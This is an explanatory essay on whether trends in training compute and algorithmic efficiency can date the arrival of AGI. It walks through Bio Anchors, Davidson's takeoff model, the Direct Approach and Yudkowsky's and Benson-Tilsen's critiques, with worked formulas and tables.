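# Can trends in language-model efficiency tell us when AGI will arrive?

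## Effective compute and the basic calculation behind an AGI date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do essentially all cognitive work at the level of human professionals. Some forecasters try to estimate when it will arrive from two trends in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers use more computation each year to train their largest models, and improvements in methods and training data keep reducing the computation needed to reach any given level of performance. A forecaster multiplies the two trends, picks an amount of computation at which AGI should become possible, and works out when the combined trend will reach it. The calculation is simple algebra, and most of the disagreement is about which amount to pick.

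### What the date is a date of

Definitions of AGI differ. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines it as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives a much stricter definition, under which a system must match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. This second report is a survey of the field from the policy institute RAND, largely drafted by language models under human direction. A system could meet the first definition years before the second, so two forecasters with identical views of the technology can give different dates.

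Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about timing for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Of these, 1,714 answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Another 774 answered a question about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

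An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They suggest that it may be a framing effect, and point out that the occupation question came after a series of questions about particular jobs, while only the task question told people to assume no major disruption to science. The next survey after the 2023 one, with answers from December 2024, still had a large gap, with dates of 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report.

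A calculation based on computation avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's intuition about the word "occupation", but it still needs a definition of AGI. Training a system that matches the best professionals presumably takes at least as much computation as training one that matches the median person, so forecasters must decide which of the two they mean before they can sensibly choose an amount.

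### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

Training a language model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, each of which is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP is often confused with FLOPS, which measures speed in operations per second. A chip that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a million seconds (about twelve days) performs 10²¹ FLOP, and ten thousand such chips perform 10²⁵. Because these numbers are so large, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The training compute of the largest models has grown about 4x a year over the last decade, according to Genewein and colleagues.

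During training, the model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its *loss* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. *Perplexity*, which is easier to interpret, is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/20 has a loss of about 3.0 and a perplexity of 20, so it is as uncertain as someone guessing the roll of a twenty-sided die. If that probability rises to 1/10, the loss falls to about 2.3 and the perplexity to 10, so lower values mean better predictions.

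A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts this error from the size of the model, the amount of data and the training compute. In its simplest form, with compute alone, it reads:

L = L∞ + k × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. L∞ is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers find k and b by fitting the curve to many training runs. If b is 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the removable part of the loss, L − L∞, by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. The first tenfold increase removes about 11% of it, and the next removes about 11% of what remains. Steady gains therefore require exponentially growing compute. Sarma and colleagues credit the standard fits to Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, and report that such laws have held over several orders of magnitude. Genewein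 and colleagues agree that the laws predict well over a limited range, but add that simple versions sometimes break down.

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, which measures its error on text. It doesn't specify the loss at which a model could run a laboratory or defend a client in court, and Sarma and colleagues describe the link between measurable quantities such as loss and general intelligence as unclear. Anyone who wants a date for AGI therefore has to get that link from another source.

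### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

A scaling law describes one set of methods, but methods change over time. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, explains it with a graph of capability against training compute. A new technique, such as a better way of representing word order or a better filter for the training data, shifts the whole line to the left. The same capability then takes less compute, and the size of the shift is the efficiency gain. As Epoch AI concedes, the name is a little misleading, because most of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

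Researchers often express the pace as a halving time, the time in which algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a fixed performance. To turn a halving time of h months into a yearly factor, count how many halvings fit into a year and raise 2 to that power:

yearly factor = 2^(12/h)

If the compute required halves every eight months, it halves one and a half times a year, which is a yearly reduction by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. A model that required 10²⁴ FLOP at the start would require half that after eight months, a quarter after sixteen and an eighth after two years, which is the same as dividing by 2.8 twice. A yearly factor of 3 corresponds to a halving time of about seven and a half months, and a factor of 10 to about three and a half. Differences in halving time that look small compound quickly. Over five years, eight-month halvings add up to a factor of about 180,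 and twelve-month halvings to 32.

Effective compute puts the two trends into a single number:

E = C × A

C is again the training compute, and A is efficiency relative to a base year, when A equals 1. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP using methods four times as efficient as those of the base year has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Base-year methods would have needed that much compute for the same result.

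Multiplying C by A makes sense only if A is the same for small and large models, and Epoch AI warns that it may not be. A new method can change the slope of the line as well as its position, and then the efficiency gain grows with compute. In that case C and A are not really separate trends, and some of the progress that seems to come from a series of new inventions comes from using a few of them with more compute.

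If we assume for now that the two can be separated, the yearly growth factor of effective compute, g, is the growth of C multiplied by the growth of A. Genewein and colleagues calculate this for the world's AI hardware. Compute per dollar improves about 1.5x a year, investment in hardware grows about 2.5x, and algorithms become about 3x as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10x a year, while stressing that the true figure could be much larger or smaller. The first two factors multiply to 3.75, close to the observed 4x growth in the largest training runs, so 10x is a reasonable round number for those runs too.

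### From a growth rate to a date

Let E₀ be the effective compute of today's largest training run. If it grows by a constant factor g each year, then after t years it is E₀ × gᵗ. Let R be the compute requirement, the effective compute at which the forecaster assumes that AGI can be trained. The trend reaches the requirement when

E₀ × gᵗ = R

and taking logarithms of both sides gives the wait:

t = log(R/E₀) / log(g)

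In base-10 logarithms, the numerator is the number of orders of magnitude still to go, and the denominator is the number covered each year.

Here is an invented example. Suppose that today's largest run has an effective compute of 10²⁷ FLOP and that AGI requires 10³⁶. Nine orders of magnitude remain. At 10x a year the trend covers one of them annually, and the wait is nine years. At 4x a year it covers 0.6, and the wait is about fifteen. Now suppose that the forecaster has misjudged R by a factor of a thousand in either direction:

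| Distance from E₀ to R | Wait at 10x a year | Wait at 4x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 orders of magnitude | 6 years | about 10 years |
| 9 orders of magnitude | 9 years | about 15 years |
| 12 orders of magnitude | 12 years | about 20 years |

Because the calculation uses a logarithm, an error of three orders of magnitude moves the date by only three years at the faster rate and five at the slower one. The method's main attraction is that it tolerates an error that would ruin most estimates.

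Errors in g, by contrast, stretch or compress the whole wait, so they shift the date by more years the further off R is. Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic progress is around 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. If training compute also grows 4x a year, nine orders of magnitude take about ten years at the low end of that interval and about four at the high end.

The formula also assumes that g stays constant, but it could fall or rise. If 4x of the example's yearly 10x comes from training compute, the largest run nine years from now will use about 260,000 times as much computation as today's. If spending on that run follows the 2.5x yearly trend in hardware investment, its budget will be roughly 3,800 times today's. Investors may well stop increasing their spending long before then. If spending stayed flat from now on, better hardware and algorithms would still increase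 effective compute by about 1.5 × 3 = 4.5x a year, so the 4x column approximates this case. AI systems that speed up AI research could instead make g rise over time, in which case the constant-rate formula gives a date that is too late.

### The dispute over the compute requirement

Researchers can roughly estimate E₀ and g from existing models. They cannot estimate R this way, because there is no agreed example of AGI whose training compute they could look up. Forecasters instead spread probability over a wide range of values for R, often using the human brain as a reference point, as the Bio Anchors model of 2020 did. Each value of R gives a date, so a range of values gives a range of dates. If effective compute grows 10x a year, even a range of twelve orders of magnitude for R becomes a range of twelve years for the date, which a government or a company could still plan around.

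Sarma and colleagues say the weak point of models based on the brain is the step from brain-equivalent compute to AGI, which is "assumed rather than demonstrated". Critics make two different claims about this step. The milder one is that R may well exist, but nobody can know it, even roughly, until someone knows how to build AGI. If so, the range of values reflects the forecaster's choice of reference point, and a careful calculation using that range adds no information. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar objection to Bio Anchors.

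The stronger claim is that R does not exist for current methods. More compute would bring a language model's loss closer to its floor without ever producing AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argues along these lines, saying that language models lack a model of the world and cannot plan. If he is right, A measures progress towards predicting text with less compute, and the equation for t has no solution however fast g grows.

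Forecasters can account for some of this in their estimates. A forecaster who gives a 40% chance (again an invented figure) that no finite R exists would cap the probability of AGI by this route at 60%, whatever the date. The median then moves to the later date at which the original distribution reached 83%, since 0.83 × 0.6 is about one half. But the 40% has to come from a judgement about what current methods lack, which can't be inferred from the growth of training compute or the halving time.

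## Forecasting models and how they choose the compute requirement

In *AI Timelines*, a published dialogue, forecasters who use compute-based models predict when AGI will arrive by estimating how much compute it takes to train and when somebody will have that much. Forecasters can't get the compute requirement, R, from existing models, so they have looked for a substitute in biology and in scaling laws.

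### Bio Anchors and the computation in nature

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate when "transformative AI" (TAI) would arrive. TAI is roughly AI that would raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. It differs slightly from AGI, since AI could transform the economy without matching professionals at everything, but later forecasters have used her numbers for both.

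Her R is a counterfactual quantity. It is the FLOP that researchers would need to train a transformative model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020, if they had two to five years to work out how. Nobody could afford to run that experiment. She therefore looked for natural processes that run or produce a human mind, estimated the computation in each, and adjusted for how 2020 methods compare with nature. Each process is an "anchor", and she used six. For four of them the formula is:

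training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second (a second of experience at human speed). H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds the model needs for each data point. D is the number of data points, which grows roughly as the number of the model's parameters (its adjustable internal values) to the power 0.8.

Three of these four anchors assume an ordinary neural network about as powerful as a brain. Cotra estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and multiplies this by ten because 2020 architectures are probably less efficient, so F is 10¹⁶. The ratio of computation to parameters is fairly stable across existing networks, which suggests that this network would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

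She calls the remaining variable, H, her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that learns to answer customer-service calls gets feedback on nearly every word, so its horizon may be seconds. Learning new skills over months, as people do, may need training episodes that last months, because evolution selected for that ability over whole generations. She considers anything from one second to several years plausible and splits the range into short, medium and long horizons, with medians of 32 seconds, about nine hours and about one year. Going from 32 seconds to a year multiplies the training compute by about a million, which accounts for most of the difference between her short-horizon estimate of 10³¹ FLOP and her long-horizon estimate of 10³⁸.

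Training would probably mix skills with different horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. In one simple model, a fraction q of the data goes to the shortest-horizon skills, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on up to skills with a 32-year horizon. The effective horizon is 4.4 years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8. R differs by about five orders of magnitude between these two cases, and Cotra had no measurement to choose between them.

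The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized F and a horizon of years but assumes only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that code for large brains, and researchers might do the same. Cotra doubts that they could design such a compact architecture quickly. She still gives the anchor some weight as a rough guide to how much of an ordinary network's training must have a long horizon.

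The remaining two anchors estimate total computation directly, without the formula. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds (32 years) performs 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the lifetime anchor before adjustment. Cotra raises it by three orders of magnitude, "somewhat arbitrarily", in part because models need far more data than people do. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text. For the evolution anchor, she assumes that 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at a time and that each performed 10⁴ FLOP per second on average, about as much as a nematode worm. Over the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

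The table lists the compute requirement for each anchor, how quickly she expects better algorithms to reduce it, and the largest reduction they can achieve by the year 2100.

| Anchor | Median R with 2020 methods | Weight | Halving time | Largest saving by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% | 3.5 years | 2 orders of magnitude |
| Network, short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% | 3 years | 2 orders of magnitude |
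| Genome | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% | 3 years | 3 orders of magnitude |
| Network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% | 2 years | 3 orders of magnitude |
| Network, long horizon | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% | 2 years | 4 orders of magnitude |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% | 2 years | 5 orders of magnitude |
| More than any of these | not estimated | 10% | none | no TAI before 2100 |

The lifetime figure is 10²⁸ rather than 10²⁷ because Cotra corrects for what companies had already done. The largest training run of 2019, for the StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around a million dollars. Cotra argues that if that much compute were enough for TAI, some company would have built it. She sets the probability of any R below 10²³ to about zero and applies a penalty that weakens as R rises to 10²⁷. This removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon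 anchor's, and barely changes the others. This is the only step that treats the absence of TAI as evidence about R, and it can only rule out low values.

The weights are judgements that she says depend on "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person". The most consequential may be the last 10%, which she gives to the possibility that even evolution's computation would not be enough. She could accept 25% there but does not see how anyone could defend 50% or more. She argues that neural networks had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with far less computation than evolution used to produce those abilities, so evolution looks like an inefficient search that engineers can beat.

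### From the anchors to 2052

Cotra turned these values into dates using the three trends of the basic calculation. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, the foundation for which she wrote Bio Anchors, summarises two of them. In her forecast, the computation that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, and spending on the largest training run climbs to about $200 billion and then grows at only 3% a year.

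She based her estimate of algorithmic progress on a 2020 measurement by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time, the two to three and a half years in the table, reasoning that researchers work directly on reducing the compute needed for a popular benchmark and nobody can yet do that for a transformative model. This incremental kind of progress lowers R a little each year until it approaches the limit in the last column.

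Cotra also considers "breakthrough" progress, an advance that would bring training TAI from impossible or astronomically expensive to broadly feasible. A breakthrough would affect the calculation most in the last row of the table, where none of the anchors is high enough. For that case, she assumes that TAI will not arrive this century if the 2020 requirement exceeds the evolution anchor, which she calls a somewhat conservative assumption. Bio Anchors therefore includes no forecast of when a missing idea will be found, only a fixed 10% probability that one is needed, with no arrival date attached.

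*Biological Anchors*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports the output as a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Even with the same trends in compute and algorithms, these figures depend a good deal on the 10% weight. If we raise that weight to the 25% that Cotra could accept and shrink the others in proportion, the median moves to the year by which the original forecast gave a 60% chance. If we raise it to 50%, the chance of TAI by 2100 is only about 44%, so the forecast has no median this century.

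Matthew Barnett, who later worked on Epoch's model, pointed out in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* that the combined distribution for R spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. He also noted that Cotra, by her own account, spent most of her time on that distribution and relatively little on prices, algorithms and spending. That was reasonable given how uncertain R is, but the other trends matter too, and later data showed that some of her estimates of them were badly off.

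Holden Karnofsky, who defended the report, accepts most of the specific weaknesses that critics have raised. But he argues in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that people expect the wrong thing of the method, which is useful for setting limits on the date. The report's construction fits this reading. At the low end, companies have tried small amounts of compute without producing TAI. At the high end, evolution did produce human intelligence, so the computation it used is at least a plausible upper limit. The anchors in between are given most of the weight and supply the median, but the evidence for them is weaker than at either end.

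### Davidson's model and the premise about 2020

Davidson adopts Cotra's distribution for R but models the path to that requirement differently. He forecasts AGI in the sense used here. The Open Philanthropy report's main explicit premise is that experts could have trained AGI with the ideas of 2020 if they had been given enough compute and two to five years to experiment. On this premise, later inventions only reduce the compute needed, and AGI comes from improving and scaling up existing approaches, without a new paradigm.

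The calculation needs something like this premise. If enough compute would have produced AGI in 2020, then R is finite, and A, the efficiency of algorithms relative to the base year, can represent every later idea, from a better data filter to a new theory of learning. The best support for the premise is probably the evolution anchor. Natural selection produced people without being guided by ideas, so a large enough search might make up for ideas that researchers lack.

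Even if we accept that argument, such a search needs environments as demanding as the natural world, and the 10⁴¹ figure counts only the activity of nervous systems. Cotra's 90% assumes that researchers have the data and environments they need, and Davidson says his model leaves out both. The argument also supports only the anchor with the highest compute requirement. It gives no reason to think that 10³¹ or 10³⁴ FLOP, the values behind the earlier dates, would be enough. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's shorter account of the work, calls R the "most subjective factor" in Bio Anchors and notes that a forecaster can put some probability on no amount being enough.

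Davidson adds a model of AI speeding up its own development. He estimates how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can readily perform 100% of cognitive tasks than AI that can readily perform 20% of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, though he considers anything from one to eight plausible. The evidence in his Open Philanthropy report is indirect. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might be enough to get from 20% to 100%, which gives about five orders of magnitude. A comparison of brain size with IQ suggests about two. In his best-guess scenario, R is 10³⁶ FLOP, so training AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks takes 10³² FLOP.

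Between those points AI does more and more of the research. Suppose AI takes over a share x of the tasks in some activity. The people who did them move to the remaining tasks, so output rises by at least a factor of 1/(1 − x). Output can rise further because developers can run many copies of the AI, but the unautomated tasks limit the gain. Under Davidson's best guess about the severity of that bottleneck, output rises by at most a factor of 1/(1 − x)³.

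| Share of tasks automated | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25x | about 2x |
| 50% | 2x | 8x |
| 75% | 4x | 64x |

The model applies this to research on algorithms and hardware as well as to the wider economy. At each time step, it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, works out how many tasks AI can perform, speeds up research accordingly, and starts the next step with the improved algorithms and chips. Growth therefore accelerates, whereas Cotra's trends are steady or slow down.

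Davidson used historical data to estimate how research spending turns into progress. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research coincided with about five doublings of the computation available per dollar. For software, the figure is about 1.25 doublings, though he calls the underlying spending estimate shaky. With his best-guess inputs, going from 20% to 100% of tasks takes about 12 years without AI's help and about five with it. When he samples over all his uncertain inputs, the median is about three years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The Open Philanthropy report puts the median date for AGI at 2043, compared with 2053 for Bio Anchors using the same distribution for R. Help from earlier AI systems accounts for about six of those ten years, and faster growth in spending accounts for about two.

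All of this makes the model's path to R more realistic, but it doesn't help us estimate R. Uncertainty about R also affects the feedback, because the model places the 20% point relative to R. If the estimate of R is too high by a factor of a thousand, AI in the model starts to speed up research far too late. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson lowers the median R from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, and his probability of getting from 20% to 100% in under a year rises from about 25% to about 40%.

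### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu wanted a compute requirement that did not depend on brains. They therefore needed a link between a model's loss and its abilities, which scaling laws do not provide. They acknowledge this gap in a passage from their essay *The Direct Approach*, quoted in *What I Read* (2023).

Their solution is a test of imitation in which a judge reads a text and tries to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. They assume that if the judge can't tell, the model is as competent as the person at whatever the text required. They apply the test to scientific work, which they treat as a threshold for TAI.

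The link to loss comes from statistics. Recall that L − L∞ is the part of the loss that a better model could remove. It also measures how much evidence an ideal judge gets from each token, on average, that a model wrote the text. To be confident at odds of 100 to 1, the judge has to accumulate ln(100), or about 4.6 units of evidence, which takes about

n = 4.6 / (L − L∞)

tokens. If the removable loss is 0.1, an ideal judge catches the model after about 46 tokens. At 0.001 it takes about 4,600, perhaps the length of a short paper. Substituting the scaling law L − L∞ = k × C^(−b) and solving for compute gives

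C = (k × n / 4.6)^(1/b)

so a forecaster who picks a length n gets a compute requirement.

Small changes in the assumptions greatly change the requirement because 1/b is large. If b is 0.15, for example, a tenfold increase in n raises the requirement by almost seven orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu also allow for people being worse than ideal judges. If a human needs ten times as much text as an ideal judge would, the requirement falls by the same factor. The scaling law comes from measurements, but the text length and the judge's skill are largely guesses, and they affect R about as strongly as the horizon length does in Bio Anchors. The scaling law also has to hold at losses far lower than any researchers have tested.

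Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses scaling laws to set an upper limit on the compute needed. The result is an upper limit because perfect imitation is harder than competence. A model might do excellent research in a style that any reader would recognise as a machine's, and so reach competence with less compute than the formula gives. This holds only if passing the imitation test implies competence. A model could write a flawless paper about an experiment that never took place, and a judge who sees only the text would have no way to know.

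Barnett's first version, in *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, put a "reasonable hard upper bound" on the compute requirement at about 10⁴⁰ FLOP and his central estimate between 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ FLOP, assuming 2022 algorithms. The central range includes the short-horizon, medium-horizon and genome anchors of Bio Anchors. This overlap is mildly encouraging for both methods, but a range of five orders of magnitude would overlap with many guesses. Barnett calls the approach "a very speculative framework" in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*.

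Epoch released the interactive model in May 2023. It combines the compute requirement with investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, all of which users can change, and calculates the probability that somebody trains TAI in each year. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* ran the model with forecasts of algorithmic progress and investment from participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022. With those inputs the model still implied TAI by 2070. When asked directly, the same forecasters put the probability of TAI by 2070 below 20%. The post concludes that they would very probably reject the model's assumptions. Since they supplied those trends themselves, they presumably disagree with the compute requirement, or with the idea that compute determines when TAI arrives.

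### The method in current use

Genewein and colleagues (2026) use the same multiplication, and their figure of about 10x a year for effective compute is based on longer records than Cotra had. The 1.5x for hardware continues a six-decade trend. The 3x for algorithms comes from image classifiers, with similar results for language models. They also cite a newer estimate, from many benchmarks, of about 6x a year. Using 6x instead of 3x raises the growth in effective compute to 22.5x a year, so an increase of nine orders of magnitude takes a little under seven years instead of nine.

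They consider growth in compute fairly predictable, but find it hard to say how that growth will translate into capabilities. Capabilities might grow in proportion to effective compute, or exponential growth in compute might produce only linear gains. So they mostly use the growth rate for conclusions that don't require a value for R. Ten more years of 10x annual growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion. Even if investment stopped growing, they expect the compute cost of a fixed AI workload to fall by at least 4x a year, so work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. This is an estimate of how cheap today's abilities could become, and it would hold even if AGI needed an idea that nobody has had yet.

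The faster rate also narrows the spread of dates that Cotra's anchors imply. The anchors' median compute requirements span 13 orders of magnitude. In Cotra's forecast, once spending reaches $200 billion, it grows 3% a year. Every two and a half years, compute per dollar doubles and algorithmic progress halves the compute required. Together, these trends increase effective compute by about 1.8x a year. Covering 13 orders of magnitude takes about 51 years at that rate, but 13 years at Genewein and colleagues' rate of 10x a year.

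In the table, "measured" means that somebody has fitted the input to data, though forecasters still have to extrapolate it.

| Model | Measured inputs | Guessed inputs | Source of the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors (2020) | Past hardware prices; efficiency gains in image classification; size and data use of existing networks | Horizon length; weights on the anchors; efficiency of networks relative to brains; future spending; slower pace and limits for algorithms | Computation in brains, genomes and evolution, adjusted by judgement |
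| Davidson's model (2023) | Past returns to hardware research and, less reliably, to software research | Distance from 20% to 100% of tasks; strength of bottlenecks; growth of future investment | The Bio Anchors distribution |
| Direct Approach (2023) | Scaling law for loss; past trends in hardware, investment and algorithms | Length of text that counts; skill of human judges; validity of the law at much lower losses | Compute at which judges can no longer tell model from human |
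| Genewein and colleagues (2026) | Growth in hardware efficiency, investment and algorithmic efficiency | How long the trends continue; how compute translates into capabilities | None; the result is a growth rate |

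## The argument that a trend cannot date an invention nobody knows how to make

Bio Anchors, Davidson's model and the Direct Approach all had to guess how much compute AGI would require. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the guess ruins the forecast and that spreading probability over many values doesn't help. He made the case in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a long fictional dialogue in which he argues with earlier forecasters and finally with a character representing Open Philanthropy. He wrote his opponents' lines himself, so the better replies come from people who answered him afterwards.

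### Three factors and one graph

Yudkowsky accepts that AGI will probably arrive at some point, since human brains show that general intelligence is possible and researchers keep making progress. His objection is to putting a date on it. We can set out the argument as three premises and a conclusion:

1. The date of AGI depends on how much compute is available over time, on how much researchers know about cognition and algorithms over time, and on a function that gives the compute needed at each level of knowledge.
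2. Forecasters can graph the available compute. They have no good graph of knowledge, and they know almost nothing about the function.
3. Ignorance of any one of these factors is enough to defeat the date.
4. Therefore nobody can date AGI from a trend in compute, however accurately they measure it.

In symbols, let C(t) be the compute available at time t, K(t) what researchers know by then, and R(K) the compute that people with knowledge K would need. AGI becomes possible when

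C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

The left side of the inequality rises as computers improve and the right side falls as knowledge accumulates, so the two should eventually cross. Yudkowsky thinks we can learn little more than this from the inequality. To get an AGI date, the basic calculation replaces R(K(t)) with R/A(t), a fixed requirement divided by the measured efficiency of algorithms. Yudkowsky thinks the estimates of R taken from biology are irrelevant, and he doubts that a steady efficiency gain can stand in for learning how to build a mind.

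Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is a joke he calls Moore's Law of Mad Science, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth falls by one point every 18 months. If the law were exactly true, we would know that the danger is growing, but not when it becomes acute, because we don't know the minimum IQ today. Somebody could assume that it is 200 and that the smartest living people have an IQ of about 190, then calculate that the ten-point gap will close in 15 years. The arithmetic is correct, but the answer is worthless because the 200 has no basis. Yudkowsky adds that estimating the minimum in several ways and combining the results would not fix this.

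The example is persuasive partly because the law is so slow. If the minimum IQ could be anywhere from 190 to 290, the date could fall anywhere in the next 150 years. Effective compute grows much faster relative to our uncertainty about R, so even a very wide range for R can leave a usable range of dates. Premise 3 is therefore too strong. Partial ignorance of a factor widens the range of dates, but it does so less when the trend is faster.

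Yudkowsky answers that nobody has such a range. The ends of the proposed range come from brains and evolution, from which he thinks we can learn nothing useful about the first AGI. So the disagreement is mainly about whether the range for R is based on knowledge, and the speed of the trend matters only if it is.

### His separate view that the dates were too late

Yudkowsky also believed that the dates in Bio Anchors were too late. His Open Philanthropy character objects that a calculation with no connection to the date of AGI can't be predictably late, and Yudkowsky concedes that the objection has some force. He answers that the biological method on its own would tell us very little about when AGI will arrive, and that he expects it sooner because of his own separate view of the field.

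His main reason is that researchers rarely lose knowledge and always have an incentive to find methods that need less computation. In 1960, perhaps the least computationally demanding method known for producing general intelligence on an enormous computer would have been an evolutionary tournament among programs, which would have taken about 10⁴³ operations. He estimates that gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small corrections, reduced that number by about ten orders of magnitude. He expects further reductions, towards the computation of a single brain. He offers this argument only to people who insist on using biology, and doesn't rely on it himself. He also declines to name a median year, though he admits that his behaviour suggests one well before 2050.

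*Biological Anchors* points out that the need for new ideas could also make AGI arrive later than a compute model predicts. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, may be unable to produce AGI, and the missing insight may take decades. Or the method that works may need more compute than deep learning, just as deep learning needs far more than the roboticist Hans Moravec allowed for in his failed forecast of 1988. Yudkowsky's expectation of earlier dates therefore depends on his own judgement of the field and doesn't follow from the three factors. His expectation has held up fairly well so far, since *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) says the conclusion of *Biological Anchors* was about twenty years too late.

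### Benson-Tilsen and the inputs that aren't growing

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen made a more specific version of the argument in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023). He defines AGI by its effects, as a system that changes the world enormously in the way humanity has, by working out how to work things out and then using the results to build powerful things. Some systems might match professionals at cognitive work without meeting this definition, or the reverse.

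Benson-Tilsen holds what he calls the "conceptual AGI" view, that people will first make AGI by combining a set of significant ideas about intelligence. His examples include gradient descent, search, probability distributions and universal computation. These ideas depend on a few exceptional thinkers, and many have to come in sequence, because one insight makes the next possible. The view is compatible with people already having all the ideas they need. He thinks they don't, though he says he does not hold this very strongly.

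He uses the view to answer an argument by Carl Shulman, an independent researcher. Shulman notes that AGI needs some unknown quantity of inputs. When inputs grow slowly, developers try few new quantities each year, so they are unlikely to reach the right one in any given year. Developers have recently been scaling up compute about four times as fast as they did for most of the history of AI. They are trying new quantities much faster, so the yearly chance of AGI should be unusually high. His argument doesn't require a precise value of R, only a reasonable chance that R lies in the range developers are now crossing.

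Benson-Tilsen replies that the argument, in this short form, is valid only if every necessary input is growing. Original thought about intelligence has grown much less than compute. Many of the new researchers work on similar problems, and many scale up or vary existing ideas. Adding people hardly speeds up progress when ideas have to come in sequence.

He also answers several arguments that the ideas needed for AGI already exist. One is that nothing obvious blocks existing systems from becoming AGI. He compares this to expecting a bridge to hold weight because nothing is stopping it, when bridges hold weight because engineers worked out how to build them. Some things do succeed by default, and he discusses animal breeding, where breeders get results without understanding the biology. But breeders start from genomes that evolution has already refined, and AI researchers have nothing comparable.

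Other people name a single missing component, such as memory or self-play (training a system against copies of itself). When a paper presents some form of that component, they conclude that AGI must be near. Benson-Tilsen objects that the first working example of a technique is usually much weaker than the general version people had in mind. For example, a program that plays a board game against itself lacks most of what made competition productive in evolution.

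A third reason is that so many people are trying to build AGI that one of them will find whatever is missing. He more or less agrees, but this is a prediction that somebody will have the ideas, and it doesn't show that anybody has them now. A forecast still needs an estimate of how long finding them will take.

He still puts the probability of AGI at 3–10% in the next 10 to 15 years and another 40–45% over the following 45 years or so, with a median of around 2075. He has little confidence in these estimates. A single number combines things he has thought about with things he knows nothing about, such as how many people will be doing original research in fifteen years. It also hides the reasoning behind it, and he worries that people copy each other's numbers until they reach a consensus that nobody has checked.

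To build a proper model, he would start with a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes the wait for a fixed number of events that occur at random at a steady average rate. Here the events would be insights, and he would use a mixture because nobody knows how many are still needed. He would then adjust the timing for changes in the number of people doing original research. This model would forecast the arrival of the missing insights, which Bio Anchors doesn't attempt.

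### Does the trend carry any information at all?

A critic who says that trends in compute can't date AGI could mean that the trend carries no information about the date, that it carries only a little, or that it only limits how late AGI is likely to be. Yudkowsky comes closest to saying that it carries none, at least when forecasters use biology to connect compute to AGI. He wants them to discard the biological estimates completely, because he thinks the estimates would distort people's thinking even as the centre of a very wide distribution.

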